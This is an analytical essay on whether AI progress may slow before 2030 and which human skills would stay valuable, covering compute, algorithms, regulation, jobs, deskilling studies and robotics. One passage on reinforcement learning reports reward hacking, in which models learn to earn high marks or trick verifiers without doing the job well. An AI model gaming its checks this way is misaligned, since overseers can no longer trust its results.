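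Training data could also run out. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that natural text will be exhausted around when growth in compute slows, and that about six years' worth of progress could then take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, because images, video and AI-written text can add to the supply. Developers that train smaller models also need less data. The usual rule is that the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 1/45 as much data as one of 2 × 10²⁹.

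The more serious doubt concerns reinforcement learning, the main source of progress in 2024 and 2025. It works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Nobody can write such a check for whether a social worker handled a family well. Hobbs and colleagues find that gains from reinforcement learning appear to carry over to other kinds of work less than gains from pretraining do. *Slowdown After 2028* goes further, suggesting that this training mostly brings out abilities the model already had.

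If these doubts are right, progress will slow unevenly. AI will keep improving at verifiable tasks, but its judgement in other fields will improve only as fast as pretraining allows. The recent acceleration in pretraining, if real, matters because it could improve the abilities that reinforcement learning helps least.

### Why Kaplan's figures weaken one argument about compute but not the other

The limits on chips and power matter less if developers can build better models without larger training runs. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If training runs had grown fourfold a year since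 GPT-4, the leading models would have passed that level in about May 2024.

The figure includes the stages after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Kaplan's statement is therefore good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that the best model of 2026 was small.

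Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Until 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight months, which means efficiency grew about threefold a year. For 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The higher numbers are for catching up with a level that some model has already reached, which is probably easier than reaching a new one.

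A simple calculation shows what a limit on training compute would do. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount each time the product of compute and efficiency doubles. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and efficiency by a factor $s$, the pace of progress is proportional to

$$\ln g + \ln s$$

The table compares this with the pace when compute grows fourfold.

| Growth in training compute | Pace if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Pace if efficiency grows 16-fold a year |
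|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 89% |
| None | 44% | 67% |

If a power shortage kept training runs at their present size, AI would progress at between two fifths and two thirds of its current pace, as long as researchers kept finding better methods as quickly as they do now.

Companies that are short of compute may not be able to make up for it with better methods, because they find those methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training a finished model takes up only a small part of a company's chip use. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

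Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Much of that pays for answering customers' requests, but the research share includes all the failed experiments, and nobody can tell in advance which experiments will fail.

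Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because some methods show their full value only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes tests comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in runs of about 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷, and the researchers extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale used in 2017, when it was introduced. A laboratory limited to the smallest runs would have seen an improvement but underestimated how much it would grow with scale.

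In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this effect makes it harder for progress to accelerate without more compute. He expects the effect to be small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so past growth in compute would have inflated the measurements only slightly. This is a guess about private data, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

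### Law and deliberate restraint

Governments already restrict compute, though not for the leading developers. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had used overseas data centres to get around the ban on importing such chips. The Business Times reported in November that one of them, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely.

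Moonshot's expectation fits Kaplan's view that research needs compute even when finished models need less. The rule would slow the companies behind the frontier but not those at it. It could still affect ordinary users, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in May. Open-weight models were then about four months behind the best closed ones, Mantell and Stewart reported in June. If the gap widens, employers that rely on cheap models will get new abilities later.

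A court could in principle halt further development of the most advanced AI models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, seeking such a halt, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Courts have little precedent for halting a whole field of research under such laws, and appeals could take years. The suit is unlikely to slow AI progress before 2030, but an early order against the companies would take effect within days, faster than any shortage.

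Some developers propose limiting their own progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's head, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

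Such a limit is hard to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score and would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on prediction error, which covers only pretraining. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

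Algorithmic progress weakens legal limits on training compute as well as the natural limits on AI. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan's figures suggest, a rule that starts at 10²⁶ misses them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, therefore wants the threshold for regulating large developers lowered to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing sites, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough for dangerous models.

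A pause on large training runs would probably delay progress by less than the length of the pause. Researchers could continue with small experiments and factories would keep making chips, so the first large training run after a one-year pause might use several times the compute of the last one before it. The delay would depend on whether the pause also covered experiments and data centre construction.

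### Which of these could act before 2030

Slower growth in compute is the most likely cause of a slowdown, because the leading companies cannot keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows, and investors and engineers can do little about that. This limit should start to show by 2028 or 2029, too late to have much effect on AI in 2030. If growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year in January 2029, AI would advance at 81% to 89% of the pace it would otherwise have had, as the table above shows. By the end of 2030 it would be only three to five months behind.

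A lasting fall in investment in 2027 would slow progress much more, because it would reduce compute for training and experiments over several years. If training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, then by the end of 2030 AI would be 1.3 to 2.2 years behind where it would otherwise have been, and further behind if having less compute for experiments also slowed the search for better methods. The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 makes a lasting fall in investment more plausible, but spending on chips would have to fall too. Anthropic's spending on chips was still growing about fourfold a year in the third quarter, before most of the fall in share prices.

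The timing of a shortage of ideas is the hardest to predict. It could begin next year or not for decades, and a company might notice it in its experiments months before outsiders saw it in benchmark scores. Evidence from late 2026 points against a shortage, and AI that helps with research could offset some of the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For all AI progress to stall before 2030, pretraining, reinforcement learning and algorithmic research would have to stop producing gains at around the same time, or governments would have to enforce a halt that covered all three. Either is possible, but far less would have to go wrong to cause a slowdown or a delay.

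## Skills that matter if progress slows or stalls

A slowdown in AI progress would not bring back the labour market of 2022, because most organisations have barely begun to use the models they already have. Most French firms that used generative AI in early 2026 had not yet seen productivity gains. If nobody released a better model after December 2026, firms could still spend years connecting existing models to their records and changing who does what. The Government Office for Science also expects AI to keep gaining capabilities through new ways of integrating it, even after a significant slowdown.

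Someone planning for slow progress should therefore start from AI as it is at the end of 2026. It can write most code, operate ordinary office software and prove famous theorems, but it fell short of the standard for a human employee in Epoch AI's trial. A delay in the next model won't restore the value of drafting routine letters if AI already does it well and cheaply.

### Call centres

Call centres show how existing AI can spread through an occupation. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline is getting steeper, but so far it amounts to about 2% a year in an occupation that many people expected AI to eliminate.

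The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general downturn would have affected both, so this is fairly good evidence that AI is involved, although customers' move to apps and websites could have had a similar effect.

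Few workers who leave call centres move into better-paid jobs. Among those in middle-income countries who change jobs, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success (helping clients get the most from a product), software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, even though the number of better-paid office jobs is growing in these countries.

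Employment in contact centres and related business services is still rising in the Philippines, a hub of the industry. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites industry association figures of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million forecast for 2026. Revenue grew by about 7% in 2025, faster than employment.

Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine total includes work such as accounting for foreign clients. Also, if a company replaces an American call centre with a smaller one in Manila, employment rises in the Philippines but falls worldwide. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when language is less of a barrier.

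The Philippine growth doesn't rule out that AI has replaced some workers. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that hiring might have been stronger without AI. The column also cites a study in which AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every call centre made that gain and passed the savings on to customers, employment would fall by about 7% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, and rise by about 7% with an elasticity of 1.5. AI could therefore have caused a decline as large as the one Revelio Labs found just by making staff faster.

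### The same AI with different effects on jobs

The British government's two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 for AI capability. In both, AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant, but it has trouble with open-ended tasks and with retaining skills it learns after deployment. The scenarios differ in how widely organisations use AI.

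| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Why progress slows after 2028 | too little compute and specialised data, limits of current designs | conflict disrupts the supply of chips |
| Adoption score | 1 | 3 |
| Displacement score | 1 | 3 |
| Main influence on adoption | public opposition, legal liability and unreliable AI hold it back | firms cheaply adapt models that anyone can download |
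| Who loses work | the most junior staff, sometimes only through reduced hiring | junior staff and some middle managers |

The office wrote these scenarios in June 2026. Both assume that AI in 2030 will be limited at producing new insights, but AI has since passed that limit in mathematics. In other respects, they assume AI will be more capable than it is now, because progress continues until 2028 in both. If progress stalled today, people could have somewhat more left to do than either scenario describes.

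In both scenarios, office workers manage several agents and check on them periodically. They spend less time on routine tasks and more on framing problems, developing ideas and checking results. Framing a problem might mean working out that sales are falling because deliveries are late, before anyone asks AI for an advertising campaign. The office expects judgement and oversight to become more valuable. It also expects only a limited number of new jobs in integrating and auditing AI. Displaced workers often take large pay cuts to change career.

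The World Economic Forum's scenarios vary in how well prepared workers are. In its Co-Pilot Economy scenario, AI skills are as common as basic computer skills were in the early 2020s, so they would earn little extra pay by themselves. The Forum expects growth in hybrid jobs that combine knowledge of AI with narrow expertise in a field, and stronger demand for problem-solving, social and managerial skills. AI takes over most administrative and basic analytical tasks, and more than 40% of skills change by 2030, barely above the 39% that employers predicted in the Forum's 2025 survey.

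In Stalled Progress, few workers have the skills to use AI well. Businesses automate routine tasks but fail to reorganise work around AI, and many displaced workers move into less secure service jobs. Skilled trades and manual occupations become more valuable. Highly skilled workers gain bargaining power because few people can do the complex tasks that AI can't. A lawyer who also knows how to use AI well would therefore stand out more in Stalled Progress than in the Co-Pilot Economy, although clients would have less money to spend.

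### The four workers when progress is slow

Software developers see the largest change of the four, as they do when progress is fast, but they keep more of the work. A developer who has maintained a hospital's booking system for six years might know why a strange rule exists and which change caused a failure two winters ago. AI that doesn't reliably retain what it learns on the job has to work this out again from incomplete records. Developers would write little code themselves and spend their time specifying what the system should do, finding faults and connecting AI to older software.

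Senior lawyers keep negotiation, strategy and sensitive decisions because they still do this work better than AI, whereas in Take-Off they mainly keep the work the law reserves for them. Junior lawyers are more exposed. Professional services firms adopt AI early in both British scenarios, and in Open Frontier they lay off junior staff.

Nurses still make clinical judgements as well as provide hands-on care. The British office expects AI to displace few health workers, partly because many people object to some uses of AI in health care. Hospitals still need nurses who can tell early that a patient is getting worse, even if AI writes the notes.

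Electricians face almost no competition from robots, which can only do repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. They also still diagnose faults themselves, a task AI takes over in Take-Off. Their main risk is a weak economy. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI share prices in 2028 reduces lending and business investment, which would probably mean fewer new offices and shops to wire. But fewer displaced office workers would retrain as electricians than in the fast scenarios.

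### Skills worth more than under fast progress

Deep knowledge of a field takes years to acquire, so its value depends on how long people can use it. Five years spent learning tax law could be useful for decades if AI stays weak at open-ended problems, but for only a few years if AI soon outperforms the experts. Such knowledge also helps people use AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites evidence that workers with more experience in a field judge the output of algorithms more accurately. Slow progress could still end abruptly, and the British office thinks a later breakthrough might catch institutions unprepared.

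Finding errors in AI's work is more useful when AI makes more of them. Suppose a checker corrects half of AI's wrong decisions but wrongly changes one in 50 of its right ones. If AI is right 90% of the time, the checker corrects 50 decisions in every 1,000 and spoils 18, a net gain of 32. If fast progress made AI much more accurate, the same checker would introduce more errors than they corrected.

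The ability to redesign how an organisation works also stays useful for longer when progress is slow. A hospital that spends a year reorganising how it discharges patients can use the new arrangement for several years. If much better models arrived every few months, the arrangement might be out of date before staff had learned it, and AI might soon do the redesigning. Someone has to know which approvals protect patients and which exist only out of habit, and to persuade the people whose jobs will change. In Stalled Progress, most businesses fail to redesign how they work, so people who can do it should be scarce.

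### Do people who rely on AI lose the skill to check it?

Employers cannot count on human checkers if using AI weakens the skill that checking requires. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' skill is often measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

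In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such AI in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors were using AI for other patients (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

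The study was observational, so the doctors' use of AI may not have caused the drop. The patients differed somewhat before and after. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have remained. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. In The Hospitalist, two of the study's authors say the drop appeared "among most endoscopists", but each doctor performed an average of 76 examinations, so the individual results are very uncertain.

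*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two related measures did not fall significantly, as they should have if the doctors had lost skill, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. The number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but there were only about 90 in total, too few to reliably show a drop of a fifth.

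A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

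| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it allows a drop of up to about 5 percentage points. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss, since well over a year passed between the first and last phases. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

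The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients while working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. That is only partly reassuring for employers, because staff who use AI every day are in the position of the Polish doctors when it fails. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss.

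Even a modest loss would matter for checking. If the checker in the example caught a fifth fewer of AI's mistakes (40% instead of 50%), the net gain would fall by almost a third, from 32 decisions per 1,000 to 22. People may also tire of AI's alerts within a day. According to *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, doctors in Montreal using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. The rate without AI stayed at about 40%, so AI's benefit had disappeared in the later examinations.

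### Learning a skill with AI

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers the loss of an established skill the easiest kind to notice and, in principle, to repair. Earlier assessments show what the doctor could do, and the remedy is to practise without AI again. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that relying too much on AI may do more harm early in a career, when doctors may never acquire essential skills. Employers have no earlier results to compare these doctors with, so the gap may show only when AI is unavailable or wrong.

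*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments on learning, which have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that the study had 52 participants and that those with AI were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, skills a developer needs to check AI's work. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved results at the time but made later unaided work worse.

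Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.

How people used AI may explain much of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mostly to people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had it write text for them lost their gains once the assistant was taken away. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was greatest among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

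Participants in all these studies chose how to use AI, which weakens the evidence. People who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask for the answer, and they might have learned less anyway. Still, the results so far favour trying a problem before asking AI, and then asking for an explanation, which requires little from a learner except time.

Medical trainees may learn better with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but it studied only six people. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, finds that trainees detect more adenomas while they have AI, but identifies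 how well they later perform without it as the main open question.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Good learning habits are of little use to people who never get a first job. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be affecting American jobs more by slowing hiring than by raising unemployment, and the youth employment studies fit that pattern. If firms let AI do the simple work that juniors used to practise on, they may save money for years before they run short of experts.

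Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year, who become experts after ten years and then work for another 30, so it has 3,000 experts. If it took on only 70 trainees a year from 2025, the number of experts would stay the same until 2035, then fall by 30 a year to about 2,700 in 2045. Returning to 100 trainees a year in 2030 would limit the shortage to 150 experts, but the shortage would last until the people from those smaller intakes retired in the 2060s.

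People choosing a career in 2030 would not see this shortage in the number of experts. Individual firms also have little reason to prevent it, because someone they pay to train may leave for a competitor. Punongbayan therefore argues in The Straits Times for paid apprenticeships in which juniors move on to harder work under supervision. Governments or professional bodies may have to share the cost, since every employer benefits from a supply of experts.

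A firm that stops training juniors is counting on AI being able to replace its experts by the time they retire. It may be right if progress is fast, but if progress is slow, the juniors who did get trained will be scarce in the late 2030s, and employers will probably have to pay more for them.

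## What could change the direction of progress, and the skills each change would favour

AI could gain very different abilities at the same overall rate of progress, and which abilities it gains determines which human skills stay scarce. For example, a system that can repair boilers but can't remember customers from one day to the next would compete with different workers than one that can remember ten years of correspondence but can't do physical work.

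### The OECD's nine scales

Hobbs and colleagues describe the profile with the OECD's nine capability scales, on which 5 is roughly human level. The table compares the levels of late 2024 with those of mid-2030 under the main scenario, in which progress continues at its recent pace, and under two variants of it.

| Ability | What it covers | Late 2024 | Progress continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-only AI |
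|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | reading and answering social cues | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | reasoning over many steps | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | new and valuable work | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | judging one's own reasoning and confidence | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | acquiring, storing and recalling knowledge | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
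| Vision | interpreting complex scenes | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | handling objects | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | acting alone in natural surroundings | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both variants fall one level short of the main scenario on three scales, so AI has made about the same overall progress in each, though this comparison is crude because a step on one scale may be harder than a step on another. In Forgetful AI, memory advances slowly, which also holds back social interaction and problem solving. In Digital-only AI, robots and the vision they need advance slowly.

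The paper has six more variants. Two of them, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, belong to its accelerating future, and in both AI matches or outperforms people on every scale. The other four assume that progress stalls or slows. If it stalls, AI might become a narrow tool, strong in fields such as coding, theorem proving and materials design but unable to combine tasks into a longer project. Or developers might build simple agents, which monitor their own work well enough to do easy computer tasks reliably but produce few new ideas. If progress slows, simple robots could still learn to cope with clutter, changing light and bad weather. Socially limited AI, the other slow-progress variant, would analyse a quarrel well from a written description but struggle to follow one in a room of five people.

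The narrow-tool variant already needs amending. Hobbs and colleagues placed it in a future where progress stalls, but the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 show that AI can advance quickly while its abilities remain uneven. The scales also hide unevenness within a single ability. For example, the AI rated 3 for knowledge, learning and memory retrieved facts superbly but learned almost nothing lasting after deployment.

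### Progress stays concentrated in work that is easy to check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark a model's answers, partly because marking by people is expensive. Marking a million attempts would cost $1,000 if a program did it for a tenth of a cent each, but $50 million if experts paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each. Developers can use another AI model as the marker, but the model in training may then learn to get high marks without doing the job well, a fault known as reward hacking.

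*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which progress levels off by late 2026. This is partly because each field needs its own verifier (the program that marks the answers) and models learn to trick the verifiers. Verifiers written by AI are often the most vulnerable. The timing was wrong, since the best models were setting records in late 2026, but problems with verifiers could still explain why AI proved famous theorems in the same autumn that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee's work. METR's November update found a similar split.

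If the split lasts, it favours work whose quality takes a long time to show, or that only the people affected can judge. A head teacher, for example, needs years to find out whether a new way of handling bullying has worked. Writing code to a clear specification, planning delivery routes and reconciling accounts would lose value. Many professions contain both kinds of work. An accountant who mostly reconciles ledgers is more exposed than one who helps a quarrelling family decide which child takes over the business.

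But clients often can't check this work either, and may settle for cheap AI. Suppose a report is worth $10,000 to a client if it comes from a good consultant, $5,000 if it comes from a poor one and $6,000 if it comes from AI, and that the AI report costs almost nothing. A client who can recognise the good consultant would pay up to $4,000 for that report. A client who can't, and who thinks good and poor consultants are equally common, expects a human report to be worth $7,500 and would pay at most $1,500. A good consultant without a reputation or a record of results therefore earns much less than an equally good one whom clients can recognise. Beginners have neither, so this change of direction helps established people most.

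### AI learns on the job, or never does

A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed once people start using it. When it seems to remember a client, software has usually added old text to its input, such as an earlier conversation or notes the model wrote for later use. An AI system with continual learning would keep new skills, as a person does.

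Updating a model's weights after each working day would create two problems. Training a network on new material tends to damage what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each employer would also need its own version of the model, because one company's secrets must not appear in another's answers.

Notes avoid both problems, but they leave things out. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in 4.4 million words over 220 working days, about six times what fits into a million-token context window (the text a model can consider at once). AI can store and search the full record, but it needs a query that will find the relevant part. An experienced employee who sees an odd invoice remembers a similar one from three years ago without looking for it.

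*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a late 2026 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, shows the limits of this makeshift memory. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. Every scored attempt starts from a fresh copy of those files, so nothing else the model learned in practice carries over.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a smaller experiment with RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control. The AI put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down. The experiment used very few layouts and tested memory within a task, not from one month to the next, but it does show how much a model's apparent competence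 can depend on the records people give it.

Continual learning may come gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. In the OECD's main scenario of continuing progress, large context windows, databases of key facts and regular retraining let AI "learn on the job" to some extent. The best model scored 69.6% in ORGWorld, where duties change during a simulated nine-hour workday, which suggests that such methods already achieve a good deal over that period.

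If AI could learn over months, people would lose the advantage of knowing a particular workplace. A purchasing manager may know which supplier pads its quotes and which one will deliver on a Sunday. A capable newcomer might need a year to learn this, while AI with access to every order and call might need weeks, and the employer could then copy the result to every branch. The manager would also lose bargaining power, because the employer would keep the knowledge if the manager left.

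AI can only learn from what it has access to. People share much of their local knowledge by talking in corridors and vans, and privacy law or a client's contract may keep AI out of the conversations that matter most. People who can explain and demonstrate their work well would gain for a time by teaching AI. Auditors would gain for longer, because tests done before release cover less of what AI does if it keeps changing afterwards, and AI that learns from staff could also learn their bad habits, such as skipping a safety check on busy days.

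If AI systems still can't learn continually on the job, knowledge of a particular workplace will keep its value even if AI is brilliant in other respects. AI would start each new assignment like a gifted temp, with detailed instructions but no experience of the workplace. Knowing why a factory's night shift went on strike in 2019 would therefore hold its value better than general knowledge of employment law. Long-serving staff would benefit more than freelancers, because people who change employer every year build up little of this local knowledge.

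### Robots catch up

Since language models began to control robots, it has become less safe to assume that robots will stay far behind chatbots, as people do when they advise a move into manual trades. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot movements directly. Such vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. General-purpose models can also control a robot by writing code, watching what happens and correcting the code. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with a very good result after five rounds.

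The best-known industrial result comes from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model on November 10. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the workflow and another moved the arms and hands, and they succeeded 96% of the time.

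Google has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long a task took or whether it kept up with the line. The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each bracket counts as one attempt, a container that needs ten would be right only 66% of the time.

Laboratory results show fast but uneven gains. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google's new robot model closes the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model always failed at both. In July, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reported that the previous generation succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, although an electrician would hardly consider these different skills.

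The simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' test has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempted ten household and industrial tasks ten times, with the room, lighting and layout changing each time.

| Model | Full successes in 100 attempts | Score, including partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

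GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. Across all models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. The hardest part of the abacus task for the robot seems to be moving the beads, rather than doing the sum as it would be for a person.

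Practical handling was also the weak point in other tests. On RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four fell behind a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to hold the handles. This suggests that some of what people know about handling objects can be put into words.

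Robot models have improved much faster since September. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that offers robot evaluations, compares each new leader in the company's index with π0, which led in October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September have doubled about every five weeks. Language models now hold the top two places in the index.

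On real robots, however, the best language model still fails at 90% of the hardest tasks. Each success takes roughly half an hour and costs about $115 in model use. These figures include the failures. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the cost per success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

With $p$ at 0.1, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about 3 minutes. If nine in ten attempts succeeded, a completed task would cost about $13, even if the robot moved no faster. Playground forecasts roughly that success rate for late 2027 if the recent pace holds. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks by then, at about $46 per completed task.

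The fast projection rests on less than three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the gain. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better at robotics than its coding scores predict. According to Playground, this is probably because laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the gain may be a one-time effect of training a neglected skill.

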